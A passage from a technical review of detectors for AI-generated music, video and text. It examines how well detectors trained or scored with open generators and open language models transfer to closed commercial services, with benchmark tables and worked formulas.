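| Lyria RealTime | closed | 2.7% | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| **Older human music wrongly flagged** | | **5.6%** | **71.6%** | **20.2%** |

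Deezer's method detected almost all of Suno's songs without having trained on any, but almost none of Lyria's. Its results on open generators varied just as widely, so its success depends on whether the training set includes a decoder with similar peaks. MusicGen and MAGNeT both use Encodec, and training on either one worked well for detecting the other. Retraining DAC on different music left its peaks in place, so for this detector the shared codec explains that transfer better than overlap in the two models' training music, the possible explanation that Liu and colleagues suggest.

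Udio and Lyria were still in the training set, so the Suno result doesn't show transfer from open models alone. Udio's and Suno's songs both came from SONICS, which may have helped, but the shared source can't have been enough on its own, since the detector missed most of Udio's songs when it had trained on Suno's.

ResNet18 looks far better until the last row, where it flagged nearly three-quarters of human recordings from a collection it hadn't trained on. This suggests that it labels unfamiliar audio as generated by default. Such a detector will do very well on generators left out of its training, but a streaming service couldn't use it. Deezer's method labels unfamiliar audio as human by default, so its low false alarm rate here is partly due to the same tendency that made it fail on Lyria.

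### ArtifactBench and the separation of recordings

A music benchmark can also give misleading results when the same recording appears in both the tuning set and the test set, perhaps as an MP3 in one and a trimmed WAV in the other. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) groups each recording with all its copies and variants and keeps each group within one part of the benchmark. Oh calls each group a lineage, but the term does not refer here to the ancestry of models.

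The benchmark has 828 tracks, of which 579 form the final test. Oh set each of four public detectors' thresholds on separate tracks so that it flagged at most 5% of real music, then ran the detectors on the test tracks without retraining. Deezer's published code for its peak method had an AUC of 0.761. It caught 96.8% of the Suno tracks and 87.5% of the Udio tracks in two sets gathered from those services, but only 33.2% of the tracks in AIME, an older collection from nine open and hosted generators.

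Its false alarm rate was 2.0% on FMA tracks and 21.1% on web recordings that Oh picked because they were hard to classify. "Real" is therefore a less dependable default than the first Deezer study suggested, at least with this threshold and on recordings like these.

Two other detectors, SpecTTTra and CLAM, had AUCs below 0.30, so they usually scored real tracks higher than generated ones. Oh's own detector, ArtifactNet, won with an AUC of 0.982, but the comparison favours it. Oh left out all tracks from the collections behind SpecTTTra and CLAM, but the test tracks come from AIME, Suno, Udio, FMA and hard web recordings, all of which Oh's earlier paper, *ArtifactNet* (2026), lists among ArtifactNet's training sources. Oh removed exact duplicates of the training audio, which prevents memorised tracks from counting, but ArtifactNet had still trained on other audio from the same sources.

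ArtifactNet is based on the hypothesis that nearly all current generators compress sound through a neural codec and lose detail in a recognisable way, which is a broader claim than Deezer's. If it is true, open codecs should be good proxies for closed services in general. The detector's results aren't a clean test of this because it was trained on more than 2,500 recent Suno and Udio tracks. Even with that training, it caught only 65.0% of the Udio tracks in ArtifactBench.

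### Speed changes

Playing a song slightly faster shifts every peak to a higher frequency. At 1.1 times the speed, peaks at 5,000 and 10,000 Hz move to 5,500 and 11,000 Hz, outside the fixed positions a detector checks. Sped-up songs are common on TikTok, so this can happen without intent to deceive.

Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, a team that includes two of the Deezer researchers, solve this by putting the frequencies on a logarithmic scale. If the speed changes by a factor α, a peak at frequency *F* moves to α · *F*, and

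log(α · *F*) = log *F* + log α

Every peak moves by the same distance, so the pattern keeps its shape. The detector slides a learned template along the scale and takes the best match, whose position also shows how much the speed changed.

The team trained on 5,000 Suno v5 songs and 5,000 FMA tracks, then tested on songs whose speed they had changed by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.4. Recall, the share of generated songs caught, can be calculated from the precision and F1 scores they report.

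| Training songs | Original peak method | Sliding template |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed only | 0.4% | 58% |
| Altered speeds | 60% | 98% |

After a pitch shift that left song length unchanged, the new detector caught only about 16% of Suno v5's songs. Its AUC was still 0.963, so the misses come mostly from where the threshold was set.

Dugelay and colleagues state that their detector does not generalise to generators outside its training set, and that every new architecture requires retraining. Without retraining, the released version of SpecTTTra, which was trained on older songs from Suno and Udio, caught practically all the Suno v3.5 songs in their test but only about 23% of those from v5.

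### Music on television

AI music is even harder to detect in the background of a television programme, because speech covers it and the recording may be poor. In *Assessing AI-Generated Music Detection in Real-World Broadcast Monitoring*, López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) tested the network design from Deezer's first study on 40 hours of real broadcasts, half with AI music and half with human music. They had trained the network on about 19,000 songs from Suno v3.5, so this experiment also depends on output from a closed model.

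The F1 score combines the share of generated clips caught with the share of flags that are right. The detector's F1 score was 0.992 on clean music but 0.186 on the broadcasts. At 0.186, it caught only about one AI clip in ten if at least half its flags were right. A version trained on music mixed with speech reached 0.472. The AUCs were 0.707 and 0.775, so moving the threshold would help only a little.

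Nobody had a list of the AI music on television, so the team labelled a track as AI-generated only if five detectors all identified a clean copy of it as AI. The detector under test was one of the five, so it had recognised every one of these tracks when clean. The fall in detection therefore comes from the broadcast conditions. The test can't show how much AI music the five detectors missed to begin with.

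### What Deezer says about its own detector

Deezer runs a detector on the music it receives. According to López-Ayala and colleagues, the company has reported that the detector classed half of daily uploads as fully AI-generated. If the deployed system also defaults to "real", that figure is more likely too low than too high. Deezer announced in a January 2026 press release, cited by Dugelay and colleagues, that it would sell the technology.

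According to the notes that accompany the published code, *AI-Music Detection* (Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues, 2025), the peak method is one component of a production system that has several other layers, that Deezer keeps improving, and whose results can differ significantly from those of the public code. The work led to two patent applications in December 2024, and the licence allows only non-commercial research.

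On its newsroom page for *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, Deezer complains that detection services remain "largely opaque and privately controlled". Publishing the method partly addresses this, but outsiders still can't examine the system that labels the uploads. The scores in MUSEBENCH and ArtifactBench are for an open stand-in, and Deezer has released too little about the system's other layers for anyone to judge how well those scores apply to it.

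## AI video: training on one open generator, testing on commercial ones

Almost every video is heavily compressed before anyone checks whether AI generated it, and compression can erase traces that are clear in a generator's raw output. In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) looked for traces that survive. They trained a detector with one open generator, Pyramid Flow, as the only source of fakes, and tested it on 15 others, five of them closed. They ignored visible mistakes such as distorted shapes, which they expect to disappear as generators improve.

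### What compression does to the traces

A video frame can be treated as a sum of wave patterns that differ in fineness and direction. Upsampling leaves peaks in this spectrum, as it does in music. Corvi and colleagues found these peaks in frames from several open generators. They also found peaks along the time axis, in how pixels change from frame to frame.

They then compressed the videos with H.264, a standard video codec that saves space by discarding fine detail and exploiting similarities between frames. Compression removed all the temporal peaks and most of the spatial ones, but the peaks along the diagonals survived. H.264 also processes each frame in blocks, which adds new peaks along the horizontal and vertical directions in both real and generated videos. A detector that relies on those directions can therefore misclassify compressed real videos as generated.

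To check this without differences in content, the team passed 100 real videos through Pyramid Flow's encoder and decoder. For each vertical frequency *u* and horizontal frequency *v*, they computed

d(u, v) = average over videos of [ Σ_w |X(u, v, w) − X̂(u, v, w)|² / Σ_w |X(u, v, w)|² ]

where X is the spectrum of the real video, X̂ that of its reconstruction, and *w* the frequency over time. Dividing by the real video's energy keeps strong low frequencies from drowning out weak high ones. The distance was close to zero at low frequencies and along the horizontal and vertical directions. It was much larger at middle-to-high diagonal frequencies, and it remained noticeable there after compression.

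MM-Det, an earlier video detector, had the same problem as DIRE. Its real training videos used one codec and most of its fakes used another. It averaged 42.4% accuracy on Corvi and colleagues' tests, which is worse than guessing. Retraining it on Pyramid Flow videos raised the average to 71.6%.

### Replacing the misleading bands

Corvi and colleagues force the detector to use the diagonal frequencies by altering its training videos. They use a wavelet transform, which splits an image into frequency bands while keeping track of where each detail occurs. The simplest version, the Haar transform, replaces two neighbouring pixel values *a* and *b* with

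low = (a + b)/√2 and high = (a − b)/√2

Two pixels with values of 10 and 6 give a low part of 11.3 and a high part of 2.8, which are enough to recover both pixels. Splitting the low part again, and then splitting the new low part, gives four bands in each direction. Doing this to both rows and columns gives 4 × 4 = 16 bands. One is a coarse version of the frame, six hold detail in only one direction, and nine hold detail in both directions, including diagonal detail.

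The training procedure then has three steps:

1. Split each frame of a fake video and of its real counterpart into the 16 bands.
2. Replace the fake's coarse band, or some of its horizontal and vertical bands, with those of the real video. Never replace the middle-to-high diagonal bands.
3. Reassemble the frame and label it fake.

Each real video gets four fake versions, one of them with no replacements. Many of these "fakes" now have a real coarse band, for example, so a detector can't rely on that band. Only the diagonal bands reliably indicate the label.

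The training and validation data began with 1,700 real YouTube clips. The team used Pyramid Flow to generate 1,700 videos from the clips' captions, and made 1,700 more by reconstructing the clips through its decoder. They used 4,200 of these 5,100 videos for training. They compressed all the fakes with H.264, which the real clips also used.

### Five closed services

The detector's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real videos passed) was 94.3% across all 15 generators. The best earlier detector, DeMamba, scored 84.0% after training on ten generators. Corvi and colleagues report an average improvement of "around 12%", which appears to be relative, since the difference is about 10 percentage points.

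| Generator | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Fakes caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 98.5% | 0.999 | 100.0% |
| FLUX video | 98.0% | 0.999 | 99.7% |
| Runway Gen-2 | 98.8% | 1.000 | 99.9% |
| Morph Studio | 97.0% | 0.993 | 97.3% |
| Moonvalley | 98.4% | 0.999 | 99.5% |
| **Mean, five closed** | **98.1%** | **0.998** | **99.3%** |
| **Mean, ten open** | **92.5%** | **0.979** | **92.2%** |

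The closed generators were easier to detect than the open ones, a surprising result that needs checking. "FLUX video" is an online service that Corvi and colleagues identify only by its web page, so the model behind it is unknown. The Sora and FLUX clips may also differ from the real ones in some way unrelated to generation. RINE, an older image detector, had an AUC of 0.007 on Sora and 0.010 on FLUX, so it almost always rated a real video as more likely to be fake than a generated one. Against the same real videos, its AUC on the open generator Allegro was 0.833. To be wrong so consistently, RINE must have been responding to a property that sets the Sora and FLUX clips apart, and the same property may have helped other detectors.

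The method's main benefit is a better-placed threshold. The team retrained DMID, Corvi's earlier image detector, on Pyramid Flow videos. The retrained DMID had an average AUC of 0.983, almost the same as the new detector's 0.985, but its accuracy at the standard threshold was only 83.8%.

The ablations follow the same pattern. These figures are averages over four generators.

| Training data and method | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
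|---|---|---|
| Videos generated from captions | 0.947 | 71.0% |
| Reconstructions added | 0.976 | 88.2% |
| Reconstructions and CutMix, a standard augmentation | 0.979 | 88.7% |
| Reconstructions and wavelet-band replacement | 0.987 | 91.8% |

Reconstructions account for about 17 of the 21 points gained, and band replacement for about four. But all four generators in this comparison are open, so it doesn't show how much either step helps on closed services. The choice of network also mattered. Under the full training method, the image network DINOv2 reached 91.8%, while Hiera, which processes several frames together, reached 73.2%. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not look for temporal traces and may need retraining when new kinds of generators appear.

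### AIGVDBench and TRACE

*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents AIGVDBench, a much larger test with more than 440,000 videos. It includes 31 sets of fakes, 20 labelled open-source and 11 closed-source. The 20 open sets come from 14 named models, some of which appear more than once because they can generate video from text, animate an image or edit a video. By default, detectors train on 14,000 videos from the open generator Open-Sora 2.0 and 14,000 real ones.

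Ma and colleagues report AUCs for 22 detectors, 19 of which did worse on the closed group than on the open one. One exception was Effort, an image detector that changes only a small part of a pretrained network. It was the best detector on the closed group, with a mean AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.875 on the open group. The groups are not strictly comparable, because the open models received captions of the real videos in the test, while the closed clips came partly from official demonstrations and users' posts, with no limits on subject or resolution.

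Cao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use two open generators as proxies. Open-Sora supplies the training fakes, and Alibaba's Wan2.2 acts as a surrogate scorer. Wan2.2 is a flow-matching model, which learns to move between noise and data along a straight path. If x₀ is the compressed form of a frame and ε is random noise, the points on the path are

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

and the velocity along it is ε − x₀. The network learns to estimate this velocity from xₜ. TRACE adds a little noise to nine frames of a suspect video, at five levels including zero, and records the network's response. Real videos tend to produce smaller responses than generated ones. A small classifier learns from the responses and from how they change between frames, while Wan2.2 itself stays frozen.

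TRACE's mean average precision was 98.29% on the open group and 95.25% on the closed group. Its lowest score in either group was 84.22%, on Sora. Cao and colleagues also tried other open video models as the scorer, including HunyuanVideo and smaller versions of Wan. All gave a useful signal, and larger, more capable models generally gave a better one.

The TRACE paper reports a 17-point lead in AUC over the strongest rival on the closed group, but its comparison leaves out Effort. TRACE's AUC on that group is 0.951, only one point above the figure Ma and colleagues report for Effort. On Sora, Effort is well ahead, with an AUC of 0.928 against TRACE's 0.815.

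Cao and colleagues' comparison also includes Corvi and colleagues' method, retrained on Open-Sora. Its mean AUC was 0.496 on the open group and 0.536 on the closed one. The retrained detector scored only 0.503 on Open-Sora itself, so it had not learned to recognise even the generator it was trained on. Its scores on other generators are therefore little evidence about transfer, and don't seriously count against the Pyramid Flow result. Cao and colleagues say that they used the same training data for every detector. If that means they left out the reconstructions, they removed the part of Corvi and colleagues' method that had contributed most.

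### Open models in the closed group

Three of the 11 generators that AIGVDBench lists as closed may not belong there. Open-Sora is listed with a 2024 date and "multi" as its version, but it is an openly released model, and a later version generated the fake videos used for training. CausVid was closed when Ma and colleagues collected their videos, as they explain in a footnote, but its weights have since been released. The third is Alibaba's Wan web service, whose clips come from several versions. Wan 2.1 is in the open group, and *VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies both CausVid and the Wan service's clips as coming from models based on Wan 2.1.

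Without these entries, the recalculated averages cover Sora, Kling, Gen-2, Gen-3, Luma, Pika, Jimeng and Vidu. The AUCs for TRACE come from Cao and colleagues, and the other AUCs come from Ma and colleagues.

| Detector | All 11 "closed" entries | Eight closed services | Three doubtful entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Effort | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| ForgeLens | 0.850 | 0.839 | 0.881 |
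| D3 | 0.766 | 0.717 | 0.896 |
| DeCoF | 0.729 | 0.676 | 0.869 |
| UnivFD | 0.653 | 0.597 | 0.801 |

The labels hardly affect the claims for the two strongest detectors, and TRACE's average precision rises from 95.25% to 95.30%. For the weaker detectors, the doubtful entries make the drop from open to closed generators look about five points smaller. DeCoF, for instance, detects Open-Sora and CausVid well but has an AUC of 0.321 on Jimeng.

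The results on the eight services still support the claim that a detector trained on one open generator can recognise closed ones. But the eight are less varied than the number 11 suggests, and none is recent. Ma and colleagues left out Veo 3 and Sora 2 because of regional restrictions and the work involved.

### FORGE and family overlap

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, include some newer services in their tests of a detector called FORGE. They start from the finding that an ordinary detector's internal representation reveals which generator made a video, a sign that it has learned the quirks of particular generators. FORGE divides a video into small pieces and gives each a score:

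priority = (importance for identifying the generator) − α · (importance for telling real from fake)

During training, FORGE disturbs the 10% of pieces with the highest priority, so the detector cannot rely on them. Without the second term (α set to zero), FORGE did no better than ordinary training, because some of the traces that identify a generator also show that the video is fake.

Zhou and colleagues tested FORGE on 29 held-out entries, where its accuracy averaged 93.9%. Some of these entries, such as Gen-3, Kling and Pika, were held out only loosely, because they come from the same product families as generators in the training set and differ mainly in who collected the videos. When the researchers removed 11 entries with family overlap, accuracy on the remaining 18 was 91.9%, compared with 87.4% for the best rival.

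That is good evidence of transfer to new families, but not of transfer from open generators to closed ones, because five of FORGE's ten training generators are commercial (Gen-3, Kling, Pika, PixVerse and Dreamina). The labels can also be inconsistent, as with Wan 2.6, which Zhou and colleagues call open-source and Sun and colleagues list as closed.

Even with commercial training data, FORGE did poorly on Sora 2. Its accuracy was 75.2% and its F1 score was 67.8%, which on a balanced test means it caught about 52% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 2% of the real videos. On Google's Veo 3, its accuracy was 95.2%.

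The team also checked whether compression explained the results. They applied the same re-encoding to real and generated videos from five entries, which did not include Sora 2 or Veo 3. As compression increased over three settings, the mean AUC fell only from 0.901 to 0.877.

### The newest closed generators

Sun and colleagues found a temporal trace that many closed generators share with open ones. Most video decoders work on groups of frames. In the common design, the first frame has its own compressed representation and each later group of four shares one, so picture quality varies slightly with a frame's position in its group. Camera footage has no such groups. To detect the trace, the researchers repeatedly reconstruct a clip with Wan2.1's public autoencoder, starting one frame later each time. The error dips whenever the autoencoder's groups line up with those from the clip's original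 decoder, which for a four-frame decoder is every fourth start.

The strength of this rhythm separated Sora videos from real ones with an AUC of 0.904, and Kling 3.0 videos with 0.872, without any training. For Veo 3.1 the AUC was 0.579, or 0.734 when the researchers scanned at a higher resolution. Gen-2 and Pika showed no rhythm. The Kling figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose an eight-frame period for it after seeing its curve. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that some closed services use decoders resembling open ones. Moderate recompression also changed the rhythm little, so compression does not destroy every temporal trace, although it removed the temporal peaks that Corvi and colleagues measured.

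The same team trained detectors only on open material and tested them on DF26, a collection of videos from ten generators released in 2025 and 2026. The closed generators in DF26 are Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1, Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6. CaDet is the team's own detector, and TimeSformer is a general video classifier.

| Detector | Training fakes | AIGVDBench, closed group | DF26, open | DF26, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
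| Effort | Open-Sora | 0.925 | 0.684 | 0.734 |
| TimeSformer | Open-Sora | 0.907 | 0.612 | 0.758 |
| CaDet, reconstructions only | Real videos passed through four open decoders | 0.919 | 0.755 | 0.513 |
| CaDet, full version | Open-Sora and the reconstructions | 0.958 | 0.782 | 0.790 |

All four detectors did much worse on the newer closed generators than on AIGVDBench's older group. Three of them did at least as well on DF26's closed generators as on its open ones, so a generator's age seems to matter more than whether its weights are open, as it did for images.

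The detector trained only on reconstructions was the exception, performing close to chance on the newest closed services. Adding reconstructions to Effort's training data also hurt its performance on closed generators. Its AUC rose from 0.843 to 0.931 on AIGVDBench's open group but fell from 0.925 to 0.773 on the closed group, and from 0.734 to 0.476 on DF26's closed generators. Corvi and colleagues' ablation could not have revealed such a drop because its four generators were all open. The full CaDet limits the drop by training one part of the detector with reconstructions and another without them, then adding the two scores.

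Sun and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.883 for CaDet on three "closed-source" models from 2026: Seedance 2.0, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3. The label is wrong for H3. MiniMax launched it as a closed model on July 31, but three days later the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported, in *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026), that developers could download it from Hugging Face.

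## Scoring closed-model text with open language models

TRACE scores a suspect video by running an open generator on it, and FakeInversion does something similar with pictures. For text, the scorer is an open language model, which computes the probability of each token given the ones before it. Grover's detector is built from the generator itself, but a surrogate scorer needs neither the generator nor, in principle, any of its output. Researchers disagree about how closely the open model has to resemble the closed one.

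### Log-likelihood and perplexity

Suppose an open model reads a text of four tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The probability of the whole text is their product, 1/64. For a text of several hundred tokens the product is inconveniently small, so researchers add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood:

log p(x) = Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, this comes to −4.16. Longer texts have lower log-likelihoods simply because they contain more tokens. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the *n* tokens and undoing the logarithm:

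perplexity = exp(−log p(x) / *n*)

The example has a perplexity of exp(4.16/4), or 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. A text whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 9.5.

Text from language models tends to have lower perplexity than human text, which uses more surprising words. The simplest detector therefore flags low perplexity, but it fails when an unusual prompt leads to an unusual answer. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, where they asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Falcon, an open model that saw the reply without the prompt, gave it a higher perplexity than it gives the average human text. Two widely used detectors address this problem by comparing a text's log-likelihood or perplexity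 with the value expected at those points in the text.

### Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, start from the hypothesis that people choose words to express a meaning, while a model favours whatever is common in its training text. Their score is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average log-likelihood the text would have if the model redrew every token, each time keeping the original words before it. The spread of that figure is σ. If pⱼ(v) is the probability of token *v* at position *j*, then

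μ = Σⱼ μⱼ, where μⱼ = Σᵥ pⱼ(v) · log pⱼ(v)

σ² = Σⱼ [ Σᵥ pⱼ(v) · (log pⱼ(v))² − μⱼ² ]

One pass through the model supplies all these probabilities. An earlier method, DetectGPT, rewrote each text about a hundred times and took 340 times as long.

If a model gives its three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 at every token of a 100-token text, the mean log-likelihood μ is −104 and the standard deviation σ is 3.47. A writer who picks the likeliest token 50 times gets a log-likelihood of −104 and a score of 0, while 65 such picks raise the log-likelihood to −93.6 and the score to 3. Bao and colleagues report that human text usually scores close to 0 and machine text around 3.

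The example also shows that their hypothesis is incomplete. A model that samples directly from these probabilities picks the most likely token half the time, so its text scores 0 on average, like the human text. Machine text can reach 3 only if something makes likely tokens more frequent, such as a sampling method that excludes rare ones or training that makes a chatbot's style more uniform.

Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts. It uses two open models with the same vocabulary, Falcon-7B and a version tuned to follow instructions, Falcon-7B-Instruct. With *p* for the probabilities from the first and *q* for those from the second, the score is

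B(x) = [ −(1/*n*) Σⱼ log qⱼ(xⱼ) ] / [ −(1/*n*) Σⱼ Σᵥ pⱼ(v) · log qⱼ(v) ]

The numerator is the logarithm of the text's perplexity under the tuned model. The denominator is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, the average value the numerator would have if each token were drawn from Falcon-7B's predictions. An unusual subject raises both. Human text scores about 1 on average, and Binoculars flags text that scores below 0.901 as machine-generated.

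The two four-token texts from earlier have log-perplexities of 1.04 and 2.25. Suppose the first is a person's plain prose, with a log-cross-perplexity of 1.05, and the second is a chatbot's answer to a strange request, with a log-cross-perplexity of 3.0. Their Binoculars scores are then 1.04/1.05 = 0.99 and 2.25/3.0 = 0.75. Binoculars classifies both correctly, even though the human text has a much lower perplexity. The real capybara passage scored 0.73.

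### First results, on ChatGPT and GPT-4

To score text from closed models, Bao and colleagues used two open models from 2021, GPT-J to supply the alternative tokens and GPT-Neo to score them. Averaged over news, stories and medical answers, the AUC was 0.962 on ChatGPT's text and 0.906 on GPT-4's. On five open models, using these surrogates instead of having each model score its own text lowered the AUC from 0.989 to 0.968. On stories, Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% of ChatGPT's output at a 1% false positive rate. The test set for each kind of text had only 150 human examples, so a 1% rate means one or two human-written stories were wrongly flagged.

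Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's news, creative writing and student essays at a false positive rate of 0.01%. At a fixed threshold, it also detected 92% of GPT-3 samples and 90% of GPT-4 samples in a large public collection. They speculate that the method works across models because modern language models share nearly identical components and probably all trained largely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If so, closed and open models resemble each other in the way the proxy inference requires. The results are dated, since they cover chatbots from 2023 and earlier.

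### Tuning the scorer on closed output

One reason to match the scorer closely to the closed model is that a fixed scorer can become less accurate as the closed model changes. In *DALD*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo on successive versions of OpenAI's models and found that accuracy mostly declined. To address this, they fine-tuned the open scorer on the closed model's writing. They took about 5,000 prompts and answers, mostly from a public collection of chatbot conversations, trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA to give the answers a higher probability, and used the tuned model as the scorer in Fast-DetectGPT.

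The table gives AUCs for two untuned scorers and for a Llama-2 tuned only on GPT-4's answers.

| Suspect text | GPT-Neo, untuned | Llama-2, untuned | Llama-2, tuned on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, medical answers | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.983 |
| GPT-4, medical answers | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.979 |
| GPT-4, news | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.995 |
| GPT-4, stories | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.998 |
| Claude 3, medical answers | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.988 |
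| Claude 3, news | 0.983 | 0.914 | 0.999 |
| Claude 3, stories | 0.945 | 0.925 | 0.998 |

Tuning helped, but the last three rows weaken the argument for matching the scorer to a particular source. A scorer tuned on GPT-4's text was nearly perfect on text from Claude, another company's model. Tuning on Claude's text instead improved these scores by less than 0.01. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the closed models of the time had similar distributions. The scorer may have learned how chatbots write in general.

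The benefit also depended on the scorer. When Zeng and colleagues tuned GPT-Neo, its AUC on Claude's text rose by no more than 0.01. The exact figures warrant some caution because their results for a tuned Llama-2 on Claude's medical answers range from 0.942 to 0.994 across tables. Tuning on output bought from OpenAI would also raise the same contractual problem as image surrogates, since the tuned scorer is itself a language model.

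### Using the closed model as the scorer

A closed model could score text itself if its interface returned enough information. Some interfaces have returned the probability of each token in user-supplied text, along with the few most probable alternatives, but Fast-DetectGPT needs the whole distribution to compute μ and σ. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the rest of the distribution.

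Their simplest method assumes that probabilities shrink by a constant factor λ from one rank to the next. Suppose the interface reveals 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11. The remaining tokens must share 0.28, so

0.11 · (λ + λ² + λ³ + …) = 0.11 · λ/(1 − λ) = 0.28

which gives λ = 0.72. The fourth token then gets a probability of 0.079, the fifth 0.057, and so on. The estimate doesn't identify these tokens, but the formulas for μ and σ need only their probabilities.

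Bao and colleagues tested several scorers on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each figure is the average AUC over the five models.

| Scorer | Access | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, with GPT-J | open | 0.906 |
| Phi-2 | open | 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | open | 0.746 |
| Llama-3-8B | open | 0.787 |
| Babbage | closed | 0.919 |
| Davinci | closed | 0.937 |
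| GPT-3.5 | closed | 0.954 |
| GPT-4 | closed | 0.955 |

With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the AUC was about 0.95, and Bao and colleagues conclude that advanced models may be the best defence against their own output. GPT-4 was the best scorer of its own text, with an AUC of 0.965 compared with 0.941 for GPT-3.5. But Babbage, a small model with about 1.3 billion weights, did as well as GPT-3.5 on ChatGPT's text, so the most closely related model is not always needed.

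The table's results for open models suggest that not every competent model makes a good scorer. Phi-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 are newer than GPT-Neo and in most respects far more capable, yet they were much worse scorers. Part of the difference may be that GPT-Neo was paired with GPT-J, while each newer model was used alone.

Glimpse depends on a service that the provider can withdraw. *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's current interface no longer offers the GPT-4 probabilities that Glimpse used by default. Researchers can therefore no longer repeat most of the Glimpse results that used GPT-4 as the scorer.

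### A direct comparison

Wong and colleagues compared the methods on the same text from eight closed models, the newest of which were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Fast-DetectGPT with its usual open scorers averaged an AUC of 0.893. DALD raised that to 0.923, and Glimpse with Davinci raised it to 0.930. Binoculars, which was not adapted to any closed model, averaged 0.974.

Their own method, kNNProxy, leaves the scorer's weights alone. It stores short contexts from GPT-4's answers together with the token that followed each one. When it scores a suspect text, it looks up the most similar stored contexts at every position and blends the tokens that followed them into the open model's prediction:

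blended probability = λ · (open model's probability) + (1 − λ) · (share among the similar contexts)

The share gives closer contexts more weight, and λ varies from token to token so that the method relies more on the stored text where it has good matches. Combined with Binoculars, the method reached 0.990. Wong and colleagues highlight a 6.45% improvement over Glimpse, the best earlier alignment method, but the improvement over plain Binoculars is 1.6%.

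Yu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *DPIC*, argue that relying on surrogate probabilities reduces accuracy too much, so they detect closed-model text without them. They ask a language model to guess the prompt behind a suspect text and answer it, then train a classifier to compare that answer with the suspect text. A chatbot's text should resemble the new answer more closely than a person's text would. They report average improvements of 6.76% on GPT-4 and 2.91% on Claude 3 over their baselines, which did not include Binoculars.

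A close match to the source helps some scorers but isn't necessary, because Binoculars does well on text from companies' models that have no known connection to its two Falcon models. Competent models can also give poor results, as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 did. Nobody has found a reliable way to tell in advance which open model will score well, so an auditor has to test candidates on some output from closed models.

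### MOSAIC and NeuroStat

The text in these comparisons came mostly from chatbots released before 2025. *Beyond Global Scalars* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test on text from newer models. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, has 16,000 pairs, each with a human text and a version rewritten by one of six models. The rewriting instructions were meant to make detection difficult, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would do on ordinary chatbot answers.

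The NeuroStat detector uses Qwen2-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights, in two ways. One branch looks for local patterns in the tokens' log-probabilities, such as a run of very predictable words inside less predictable prose. It adjusts the strength of these patterns using the model's uncertainty and how highly it ranked the actual tokens, both averaged over the text. The other branch uses Qwen's internal representation of the text, which reflects wording and style. A small network combines the outputs of both branches into a verdict.

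NeuroStat is not a surrogate scorer in the original sense, because Li and colleagues trained every part of it, including all of Qwen's weights, on 500 pairs of human texts and machine-polished versions. The pairs come from a 2024 dataset, so they can't contain output from the six models in the test.

| Source of the text | Access | AUC | Fakes caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
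| GPT-5.4 | closed | 0.796 | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 0.813 | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 0.827 | 56.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | listed as closed | 0.841 | 58.8% |
| GLM-5.0 | open | 0.862 | 62.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | open | 0.865 | 62.9% |
| **All six** | | **0.834** | **57.7%** |

Li and colleagues describe the gap between open and closed sources as 3 to 7 AUC points, where a point is 0.01. That range fits GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, but MiniMax trails the open models by only about two points. Two open sources are also too few to establish that access explains the gap. The three American models all score below the three Chinese ones, and Qwen is Chinese as well, so similar training data could also explain the ranking.

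They infer that a surrogate needn't reproduce the source's distribution, and that it is enough to measure how well "a competent language model predicts the observed tokens". They cite Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars as examples. But on MOSAIC, with Qwen2-0.5B as the reference model and no training, those two methods had AUCs of 0.464 and 0.486, slightly worse than chance. The small reference model and the deliberately difficult text may both have contributed. NeuroStat's success shows that a small open model can learn to recognise text from newer closed models, but it doesn't show that the small model's probabilities suffice without training.

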